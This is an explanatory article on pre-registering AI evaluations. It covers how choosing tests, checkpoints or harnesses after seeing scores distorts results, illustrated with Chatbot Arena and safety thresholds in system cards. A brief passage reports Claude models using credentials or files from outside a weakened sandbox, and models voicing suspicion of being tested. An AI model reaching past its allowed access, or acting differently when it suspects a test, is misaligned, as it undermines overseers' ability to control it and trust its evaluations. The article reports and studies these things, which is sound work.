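# Fixing AI evaluation tests in advance and adding tests later

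## What is a test battery, and when can it be fixed?

AI evaluation measures what an AI model can do, or how it tends to behave, by giving it tasks and scoring the answers. Developers evaluate their models during development and before release, and government institutes, private firms and academics also run evaluations. Most evaluations combine many tests. A test battery is the whole set of tests, with its scoring and weighting, that someone uses to judge a model, for instance to decide whether it outperforms a rival or is safe to release.

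People can choose a test battery before or after they see how the model does. Someone who chooses it afterwards can bias the judgement even if they mark every answer correctly. Fixing the battery in advance prevents this, but it also commits everyone to any mistakes and gaps already in it.

### From a single question to a verdict

The smallest piece of a test is the item, one question or problem. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) splits evaluation into three operations, which in simplified notation are:

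Evaluate(m, Q) = Aggregate of Score(m, q) over every item q in Select(Q)

Here m is the model and Q is the benchmark, a reusable set of items with a scoring rule. Select picks the items, Score marks the model on each one, and Aggregate combines the marks, most simply by averaging them. A late change can alter any of these steps. Dropping a badly worded question changes Select, accepting an answer previously marked wrong changes Score, and giving mathematics twice the weight of history changes Aggregate.

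To get a score from a test item, somebody has to write the prompt (the text that puts the item to the model) and decide how long the model may reason, which tools it may use, how many attempts it gets and who or what grades the result. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software, tools and settings through which a model takes a test. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, treats the choice of items, the prompt format, the querying and the scoring as one "evaluation protocol". The network also asks evaluators to record even which company's servers ran the model. Such details matter because, as *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) found, a configuration choice that evaluators rarely report can change which model comes top.

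The mix of subjects in a battery can also affect which model ranks higher. Among the openly available models in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of pairs swap places between science questions and questions on art and sports, so the winner in those pairs depends on how much of each the battery contains. A benchmark's influence can also change without anyone adjusting its weight. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits many benchmarks onto a common scale, points out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty in effect doubles its influence.

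The last step is a ranking or a threshold. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a threshold in its July 2026 system card (the safety and capability report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5. It treats any score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as "notable". Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872, so a small change in scoring could have put the first result below the threshold.

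### One model from pretraining to monitoring

There were also many points in Opus 5's development at which someone could have fixed the tests or the model. Development began with pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Post-training followed, to turn the pretrained model into an assistant that behaves as Anthropic wants. Along the way, Anthropic saved snapshots, called checkpoints, and ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several of them, as well as on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

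So people were seeing scores while the model could still change. Tuning here means any change to a model or its settings, from further training to a reworded prompt, made while someone can see how the model scores. Choosing which checkpoint to release has much the same effect, because the person choosing can pick the one that happened to score well.

Anthropic says it bases its final risk determination on the release candidate's capabilities and the trend across earlier snapshots. It publishes the system card alongside the model. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations itself, with some help from outside testers. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists three outside testers before release: the UK government's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the non-profit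 evaluator METR.

Outside testers do not always test the model that the public gets. The commentator thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 for a report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and that this version was stronger at AI research than the released one.

Evaluators can still tune a model after training ends, without changing its weights. When they test for dangerous abilities, they deliberately try to get the best performance out of the finished model, a process known as elicitation. They rewrite prompts, supply tools, or generate several answers and keep the best. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that found gains comparable to using five to twenty times as much training compute.

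After release, the developer monitors the model and usually keeps changing it. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, a new round of safety evaluations for an update to two existing models. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) suggests further testing whenever a system changes significantly, for example when it gains web search or a longer memory for text. Each such version needs its own date.

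### Three dates and why their order matters

Any claim about a score involves three dates: when the evaluators fixed the tests, when the developer (or the evaluator doing the elicitation) stopped tuning the model, and when anyone able to influence the tests or the model first saw results.

A freeze settles the first of these. It is the date after which the battery may change only by a recorded amendment. An amendment is any addition, removal, correction or reweighting of tests. In an invented example of what goes wrong without a freeze, two models take four equally weighted tests.

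| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 65 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 60 | 68 | 67 |

If the tests and both models were final before anyone saw a score, B wins by two points. If the organiser instead looks at the scores, decides that Test 4 is unreliable and drops it, A wins, 70 to 66.7. A also wins, 68 to 67, if the organiser keeps Test 4 but A's developer sees the model's score of 50 on it, tries new prompts until the model scores 62, and enters that version.

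Nobody has obviously cheated, since Test 4 may really be unreliable and the new prompt may really be better. But a reader who sees only the final table can't tell a good reason from a convenient one. With the dates, the reader at least knows whether the reason came before the result.

Evaluators usually show that they fixed their tests before seeing the results by pre-registering, which means lodging a time-stamped plan of tests, scoring and analysis before the results exist. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes this for AI evaluations generally. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) is an unusually clear example. (P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives the desired result.) The researchers first ran 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, configurations, exclusion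 rules and thresholds, and only then tested models that had not existed on that day. They counted the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, as confirmatory, the term for results of analyses fixed in advance. They labelled their follow-up on five later models exploratory, a term that normally covers analyses chosen after someone has seen data.

The model's date also needs protection, because a provider can change the model it serves. The software in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) compares the model identifier returned by each call with the recorded one and aborts if they differ.

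But a test battery fixed early for one party can be late for another, so calling tests "fixed in advance" means little until we know which step they were fixed before. The AI Security Institute writes its methods, scoring protocols and even draft reports before it starts setting up the model for testing, and calls this preregistration. It leaves final prompts and settings out of the plan because it can only work those out once it has access to the model. Preregistration is a sensible check on the institute's own choices, but it doesn't constrain a developer who has already spent months tuning against similar tests.

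### Why one set of tests cannot do two jobs

Developers need feedback, so they need tests they can use repeatedly. During tuning, the team checks the score on a development test, changes something and checks again. A final test measures how well the resulting system performs.

Using the same items for elicitation and evaluation inflates the result. Suppose a team tries twenty prompts on the same fifty questions and keeps the best. Each score depends partly on the model's ability and partly on luck in how well the prompt's wording suits those questions. The top score therefore includes some luck, most of which the team should expect to lose on new questions. The AI Security Institute warns of this overestimate.

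The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls the failure to separate them one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the items three ways, with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for getting a feel for the model's behaviour
- a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, for adjusting prompts and settings
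- an evaluation set of 20–30%, which evaluators leave alone until tuning is over

It presents these shares as a rule of thumb. The drawback is that a benchmark of 100 items leaves only 20 to 30 for the final evaluation, so each item moves the final score by three to five percentage points. The network notes that with thousands of items, there is no need to use most of them for tuning.

Once a team acts on the results of a final test, that test becomes a development test and no longer provides independent evidence. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) describes a system for generating personalised content. The team fixed the formal dataset, scoring rules and stopping criteria before the formal run, and capped the number of changes they could make to the system. They accepted that once they had revealed the dataset, they could not tune a later version on it and then present the dataset again as independent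 evidence. A developer who releases a new version every few months will therefore need new final items or a held-out set, which is a stock of items that evaluators keep from the developer and the public. Keeping items secret also guards against contamination, which is the presence of test items, their answers or close copies in a model's training data.

All this applies to safety scores as much as to capability scores. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran Claude models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That is a large improvement if the scenarios played no part in training, but the drop is much weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere if they, or similar ones, helped guide it. Anthropic also says that the 5.2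 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Who could gain from a late change

The developer has the most obvious motive to influence which tests are used. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's model took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from nine evaluations, with 59 points against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Swapping one of the nine could plausibly have reversed the order. By November 2026 the lead had passed to Claude Fable 5.2 with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, which notes that both companies cite the index. On a test for dangerous abilities, a developer who wants to release a model gains from a lower score.

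Benchmark owners such as Artificial Analysis want people to keep using their tests. A test is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them, which gives its owner a good reason to replace it. The owner also has a commercial reason to prefer a replacement whose results make news.

Outside evaluators face subtler pressures. The AI Security Institute says evaluators in its field often work against a release deadline. Dropping a test that broke halfway through is quicker than repairing it. Evaluators also depend on developers for access, which could make it awkward to add a test the developer doesn't want.

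A regulator could also gain by adding a test later, either one that justifies a decision it has already made or, after an accident, one that the model is bound to fail. Public bodies have begun to hold tests themselves. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary scheme in which NIST, the American standards agency (which is not a regulator), runs models on test data their developers have not seen.

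None of this is evidence of bad faith, and some late changes are reasonable. In the Opus 5 system card, for example, Anthropic adds two measures to an RNA design task and says it chose them after finding that they separate its recent models better than the measures it used to report.

### Ranking, tracking and clearing

How much a late change matters depends on what the battery is for. To rank models, evaluators need to give every model the same battery at the same time. They can replace the battery for the next round of rankings if they do so for every model and none of the models' developers helped choose the new one.

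Revising a test battery is a bigger problem when it is used to track progress. A chart of scores from 2024 to 2026 is meaningful only if the scores are comparable, and each revision may make them incomparable. Evaluators usually address this with a linking run, in which they test the same models on the old and new versions so that they can convert one set of scores into the other.

Fixing a test battery in advance is hardest when the tests are used to clear a model as safe. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic assesses the model against named thresholds, including the ability to help create novel biological weapons and a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development. Anthropic judges whether the model has crossed each threshold from many tests rather than from a single score, and thezvi complains that outsiders can't tell what higher number would have triggered the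 biological one. The AI Security Institute aims to tie each threshold to a set of evaluations and define beforehand which results would cross it.

For its biological tests on Opus 5, Anthropic reports the highest score from any snapshot. Selecting the highest score would overstate the model's ability in a ranking, but it is the cautious choice in a search for danger.

The tests a safety battery omits can matter more than how it weighs the tests it includes. Anthropic gave Opus 5 only automated biological tests, without expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help) or trials with human participants, because it had judged the model no more capable in this area than Mythos 5. If that judgement was wrong, a strict freeze would have prevented evaluators from adding the missing tests. The AI Security Institute has piloted tiered testing, in which worrying results from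 quick automated tests trigger slower and deeper ones. Evaluators can write down such a rule before they see any results and still add tests later.

Omitting a newly invented test leaves a ranking slightly out of date, but it may make a safety clearance wrong in a way that hurts people. Yet anyone who can add tests late can also pick them for their results. This raises the questions of whether evaluators should freeze the battery before tuning begins, which parts they should freeze, what should justify an amendment afterward, and who should get to make it.

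## How far can choosing tests afterwards distort a score?

The case for fixing tests in advance depends partly on how much choosing them later can distort a score. We can calculate this distortion in simple cases, where someone who chooses tests after seeing the scores can give one of two equally good models a lead of several points.

### Keeping the tests that suit one model

Suppose models A and B are equally good and take 20 tests. On each test, A's score minus B's varies randomly, following a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of 3 points. Each test's result is independent of the others. A's average lead over all 20 tests should then be close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

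Now A's developer looks at the results and reports only A's five best tests. In 20 random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, the top five average about 1.21. A's expected lead is therefore:

3 × 1.21 ≈ 3.6 points

The size of this false lead depends on how many tests the developer leaves out.

| Tests reported, out of 20 | A's expected lead (points) |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 0 |
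| Best 19 | 0.3 |
| Best 15 | 1.2 |
| Best 10 | 2.3 |
| Best 5 | 3.6 |
| Best 1 | 5.6 |

Dropping one inconvenient test out of 20 distorts a score little on average, but picking a short list of tests out of a long one distorts it a lot. For comparison, Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index by one point.

Choosing tests afterwards can also reverse a real difference. If A were truly 2 points worse than B on every test, its five best results would still put it ahead by 1.6 points on average.

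Real tests overlap, which weakens the effect. A model that leads on one coding test tends to lead on another, so choosing between them changes its lead less. If every pair of score differences had a correlation of 0.5, the lead from picking five tests would fall from 3.6 points to about 2.6.

A reader who knew that the developer had run 20 tests and kept the best five could allow for the selection, but readers usually see only the five and don't know how many others were run. Psychologists call a related habit HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known". Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, argue that machine learning researchers may do it when they choose a dataset or a performance metric, or when they try many ideas on a benchmark and publish only the most promising.

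### Keeping the best of many versions

A developer can get a similar boost by keeping the tests fixed and choosing the best-scoring of several models. Suppose a team has ten checkpoints of equal ability, and luck moves each one's score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will be about 3.1 points above the true level on average. With 100 checkpoints, it will be about 5 points above, so each extra checkpoint adds less.

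A common approximation for the gain from picking the best of N versions is:

Expected gain ≈ σ × √(2 ln N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The formula gives a somewhat high estimate unless N is enormous. It also assumes that chance affects each version's score independently, but checkpoints of one model that take the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, which makes the gain smaller.

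If the checkpoints differ in ability, some of the gain is real. Under the bell-curve assumption, the real share of the top scorer's advantage is:

(spread in true ability)² ÷ [(spread in true ability)² + (spread from luck)²]

If both spreads are 2 points, the team should expect to keep half the advantage on a fresh test and lose the other half.

### How repeated scores give away the answers

A developer who uses each score to design the next attempt can inflate the final score much more than one who only picks the best-scoring attempt at the end. This is called adaptive overfitting. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, so the model comes to fit the peculiarities of one test set.

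Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how much can leak. They consider a competition in which every question has two possible answers and entrants see only their total score. The attacker needs no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit many answer sheets filled in at random.
2. Keep the sheets that scored at least 50%.
3. On each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sheets gave.

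Each kept sheet matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 500 random sheets, the final sheet should score about 58%, while the best single sheet of the 500 would score only about 52.4%. On new questions, both would score 50%.

The false gain from this attack grows roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions, so four times as many submissions produce about twice the gain. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the final answer sheet scored much better than chance on the 4,000 answers used for the public leaderboard, but no better than chance on another 8,000.

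An analyst can make the same mistake innocently. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, another 10,000 held back for checking, and 10,000 variables. The labels were coin flips, so no method could truly predict them better than half the time. The analyst kept the variables that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, which scored over 63% accuracy when checked on the same held-back examples.

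The analyst had followed a common routine, and the only error was using the held-back examples twice. A team runs a similar loop when it rewrites a prompt, checks the benchmark score, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats.

### Returning less information

Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions, deals with this problem by using some of the hidden answers for the public leaderboard during the contest and the rest for the final ranking. It also limits how often people can submit. This protects the final ranking, but scores on the public leaderboard can still become inflated.

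Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, withholds most of the scores. In terms of accuracy, it works as follows:

1. The organiser sets a minimum step, say 1 point.
2. An entrant submits a model, and the organiser scores it privately.
3. If the score beats the entrant's previous best by more than the step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, the organiser just repeats the previous best.

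Suppose an entrant's best score so far is 80. Submissions that score 80.6 and 74 both get the reply "80", while one that scores 81.4 gets "81". The entrant can't tell a slightly better submission from a much worse one, and so can't build on small lucky fluctuations. With a step of 1 point, the reported score can improve at most about 100 times, however many models the entrant submits, which limits how much anyone can learn about the hidden answers.

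Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's worst error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3), with k and n as before, and that no method can do better than (log k / n)^(1/2). Because the Ladder's bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, even thousands of them add limited error. A second version of the Ladder needs no preset step. It compares the new model's errors with those of the previous best, question by question, and publishes a score only if the improvement is larger than the chance variation in that comparison.

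The Ladder is weaker when one competitor holds several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts would require about ten times as many questions as one.

Dwork and colleagues propose a different safeguard, the reusable holdout. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the held-back data. When the analyst asks how well an idea performs, the algorithm compares the results on the training data and the held-back data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-back result with some random noise added. Each time this happens, it deducts one unit from a fixed budget, and it stops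 answering when the budget runs out.

An analyst can therefore ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. This result is encouraging, but Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their proof requires, so the proof's full guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Both methods protect a fixed set of questions from the people taking the test, but neither would stop an organiser from looking at the leaderboard and dropping an inconvenient test.

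### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about late choice in language models concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength θ and assumes:

Probability that model i beats model j = θᵢ ÷ (θᵢ + θⱼ)

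The published Arena Score is a logarithm of that strength, scaled like a chess rating. A model that scores 50 points higher than another should win about 57% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased model variants on the site and could then keep all but one of the scores private. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models are ranked there. They analysed about 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find the private variants, they collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them.

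"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributes 27 variants to Meta, 10 to Google and none to academic laboratories. Including the separate leaderboard for images brings Meta's total to 43. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it, and Meta's may be unusually high because the three months included its preparations to release Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues then estimated, using a simulation, that a developer who tests 20 variants and keeps the best gains about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants, which contradicts the main text and the appendix. They also tried this on the real site, where two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

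Arena (formerly LMArena), which runs the site, disputes much of this. It says any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, and it helped Cohere test nine models before release. It puts the boost at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and says this gradually shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also points out that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical copies overlap.

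A 17-point gap is indeed unremarkable given ranges of about 20 points either side, but that doesn't answer the criticism. Singh and colleagues argue that ordinary luck was enough to move a model past four competitors, and that a developer with two entries could publish the one that happened to score higher.

Estimates of the distortion differ largely because of whether they treat the variants as identical. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the standard deviation due to luck at about 6.3 points for a score after 3,000 votes. For variants that truly differ, it uses an illustrative standard deviation of 20 points. The table applies the exact averages for a bell curve to both cases.

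| Variants tested | Gain if all are identical | Gain if true spread is 20 points | Part of the latter due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

For 50 identical variants, the result is 14 points, fairly close to Arena's 11. Singh and colleagues get 18 from the √(2 ln N) approximation. With a true spread of 20 points, the gain is more than three times as large, but about nine-tenths of it is real, in that voters would keep preferring the chosen variant.

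*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note that appears to come from the site's operators, objects that the simulation mixes lucky scores with real differences between variants. It argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. It also objects that the simulation merely drew numbers from a bell curve of arbitrary width. The paper now describes simulated battles scored with the Bradley–Terry model, so the researchers seem to have revised that part, but they still assume the spread between variants.

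Whether the operators are right depends on what the score is used for. It only slightly overstates how much Arena's visitors like the released model. But using it to compare developers is unfair unless they all get a similar number of attempts, because a developer that enters many variants can overtake one that enters a single model, even if the variants are weaker on average. The score is also weaker evidence of general ability, because the developer picked the variant that best pleased these particular voters.

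Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison replied that this doesn't address developers trying dozens of models and leaving the scores of the unreleased ones unpublished. He added that this also hides useful information about how good those developers are at building models.

Arena proposed to mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The mark would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes are a good remedy because they weren't used to select the model. Counting only the fresh votes would remove all of the gain that came from luck, whereas pooling 2,000 fresh votes with 3,000 old ones would leave roughly 60% of it.

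A developer can also earn a score with one model and release another, as Meta did with Llama 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025) in April 2025, LMArena's operators said that Meta's listed entry was a version customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. They added the publicly downloadable version to the site and said they would tighten their policies. According to its policy page, LMArena (2025) has logged every change to its scoring method in a public changelog since September 2025.

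Removing models can also bias a leaderboard, even if nobody alters a vote or a question. Singh and colleagues count 205 of the 243 public models as effectively retired because they appeared in almost no battles in March and April 2025. The site's code listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, they retired one halfway through, just before the questions shifted towards tasks on which it beat two of its rivals. The retired model finished lower than it should have, and those two rivals finished higher.

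### What happened when researchers wrote new tests

Despite these calculations, the evidence suggests that years of reuse have not made the best-known image recognition benchmarks worthless. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had been using for years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new ImageNet set fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in largely the same order. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder pictures rather than to overfitting.

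Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They found little sign of substantial overfitting in most of the competitions.

Blum and Hardt had seen the same thing in a single contest to predict the quality of photographs, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. Its public leaderboard used 3,600 hidden answers. When they recalculated the rankings with the Ladder, only a few places in the top ten changed. The original order was already uncertain, because after correcting for the number of comparisons, they could confidently separate only two of the nine runners-up from the leader.

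Reuse did so little harm partly because most competitors aren't attackers. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the old one is in effect following the Ladder's rule voluntarily. Another reason is that leading entries tend to resemble each other. In the photograph contest they failed on much the same pictures, so a lucky set of questions raised all their scores together without changing their ranking.

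This reassurance may not carry over to language models. ImageNet researchers mostly competed on a single agreed score, but a language model's developer can choose among dozens of benchmarks and many ways of running each. Even if the ranking on one test is stable, the developer can still make its model look better by choosing which test to report.

There is also some evidence that language models can improve on one benchmark without improving elsewhere. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, drawing 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Chatbot Arena battles. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. The scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

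Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about the live site, where people vote on new prompts. That is a fair objection to the claim about Arena rankings, but the experiment still shows that a model can more than double its win rate on one benchmark while getting no better on another. It doesn't show how often the rankings of leading models are wrong for this reason, because it involved one small model deliberately trained on similar prompts. The ImageNet method of writing new questions by the original procedure and retesting the old models would be more informative.

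### When a late choice decides the result

Readers can check a reported lead by comparing it with the lead that test selection alone could have produced. If the difference between models A and B varies by 3 points from test to test, B's supporters can probably find a respectable set of tests on which B wins when A's average lead is one point, but they can't when it is 15. On an equally weighted index of nine such tests, dropping the two least favourable to B would cut A's lead by about one point on average.

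Larger tests reduce the effect of luck, but not the effect of the mix of subjects. If model A is better at mathematics and model B at history, whoever chooses the subjects can decide which model scores higher, even with a million questions in each subject.

When all the scores are available, readers can test how much the choice of tests matters. Bell and Kampman recommend multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat an analysis under every reasonable set of decisions and report how often the conclusion holds. A computer can quickly check all 15,504 ways to pick five tests out of 20. If A leads in nearly all of them, it hardly matters who picked the five or when. But readers can do this only if the developer publishes the 15 results it left out, and the analysis can't account for tests that nobody ran.

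Choosing tests late is also less dangerous when the person choosing can't see which model benefits. An organiser who drops a broken test before looking at any scores may still make a bad decision, but can't steer it towards a favourite. The researchers who preregistered for the next language model protected themselves this way by fixing their configurations before the model existed.

Small errors matter most when a test has a pass mark. A shift of 0.003 would have taken the lower of Claude Opus 5's two virology scores out of the "notable" range. Selection can lower a score as much as it can raise one, which makes a model look safer on tests for dangerous abilities. If luck gives scores a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest-scoring of ten equally capable checkpoints would look about 3 points safer than it is. Adding tests can cause the opposite error when one bad result is enough to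 fail a model, because each extra test is another chance to fail by bad luck.

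## What should be written down before tuning, and how can the date be proved?

An evaluation choice left open when tuning starts can later be made in a way that distorts the score. A registration settles choices in writing beforehand, so its value depends on how many it covers and whether outsiders can trust its date.

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, lay out a full procedure for this, which they believe is the first for AI evaluations. It has six phases:

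1. **Goals and objectives.** The team states why it is evaluating, what it is evaluating and what would count as success.
2. **Evaluation design.** It chooses its methods, justifies them and specifies the analysis.
3. **Project plan.** It writes a plan and circulates it for comment. At step 3.2, it lodges everything so far in a time-stamped repository.
4. **Data collection.** It runs pilots and then the full evaluation.
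5. **Data analysis.** It carries out the planned analysis and looks into anything unexpected.
6. **Conclusions and review.** At step 6.4, it lodges a final report that explains every deviation from the plan.

Carro and colleagues call steps 3.2 and 6.4 the "desirable minimum". Without the final report, readers would have to compare two long documents to find the deviations.

A public registration lets outsiders comment before the run, while a private one, held by a trusted third party or a review board, keeps sensitive details confidential. When a team tests a system repeatedly during development, Carro and colleagues suggest specifying in advance which tests will track progress and which will evaluate the finished model. Otherwise, a team that watches ten tests during tuning can later call any of them the final one.

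The procedure lets analysts decide which tasks to exclude as late as the start of phase 5, when they have already begun looking at the data. This is too loose for a ranking or a safety threshold, because analysts have to document their reasons but can still choose ones that suit the result they want. Fixing the grounds for exclusion at step 3.2 would be safer.

Vague entries can do as much harm as missing ones. Carro and colleagues reconstruct a plan for an exercise in which Casper and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that made GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, state obvious falsehoods. The reconstructed aim was to make more than 70% of the answers false using a reasonably diverse set of prompts. The answers were false 74% of the time, but the prompts were mostly about a few political topics, and the team had no measure of diversity. Readers can therefore disagree about whether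 the exercise succeeded. A minimum diversity score fixed in advance would have settled the question.

### What a complete registration contains

The table lists the choices a registration should fix. Some come from PREP-Eval, and others are settings that evaluators have found to change scores.

| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Test items | The name and version of each set, and whether it is for development or the final test |
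| Prompts | The exact text, including any standing instructions to the model |
| Harness | The software and its version, the tools, the memory and settings such as randomness |
| Compute allowance | The reasoning effort, the limits on time and length, and the budget |
| Attempts | The number of tries per item, how to combine them, and when to retry after an error |
| Scoring | The answer key or grading rules, and the version of any model used as a grader |
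| Exclusions | The grounds for leaving out an item or a run |
| Weights | How marks on items become test scores and an overall score |
| Thresholds | The result that counts as a pass, a win or a warning |
| Model version | The exact identifier and the company serving the model, or a rule for choosing them |

The rule for combining marks can decide which model comes first. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, three models had to work out the laws of an invented world in which force produces speed rather than acceleration. A run counted as a pass only if the model got the content right at every stage and organised its rules well, for example without stating the same one twice. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three runs out of five, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. On content alone, GPT-5.5 would have passed all five and Claude still three. Either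 rule is reasonable, so a reader needs to know that the researcher chose one before seeing which model it put first.

The same study shows how specific a scoring rule has to be. The models may not use certain words from modern physics, such as "acceleration", and naming a banned concept only to deny that it applies still counts as using it. Without the rule about denials, a grader could decide such cases either way. Two language models grade every answer, and if they disagree more than 25% of the time, a person decides the disputed cases. The researcher also registered the 25% threshold, because otherwise he could have called for a human audit only when he disliked the results.

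The number of items can differ between evaluators who use the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model repairs real faults in software. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the 484 tasks it has validated on its own systems, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI ran only 477 when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because of technical problems. Suppose a model can solve 350 of the 500 tasks, which is 70%. If it would fail all 23 tasks that OpenAI left out, its score on the other 477 would be 73.4%.

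### One model under two harnesses

The harness can matter more than all these choices. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, the benchmark's owner published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses behind these scores. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

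ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
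| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Each of the two published headline scores is the best of six, so they differ in effort as well as harness. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both run at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. Effort changes the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter.

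The compute allowance can also determine the result. With a registered budget of $25,000 per run, every Standard harness run would have exceeded the limit and every Provider Adapter run would have stayed within it.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model performs with its maker's own tools. It now reports results from both, clearly labelled. An evaluator could register either or both, as long as the plan specifies which score will support which claim.

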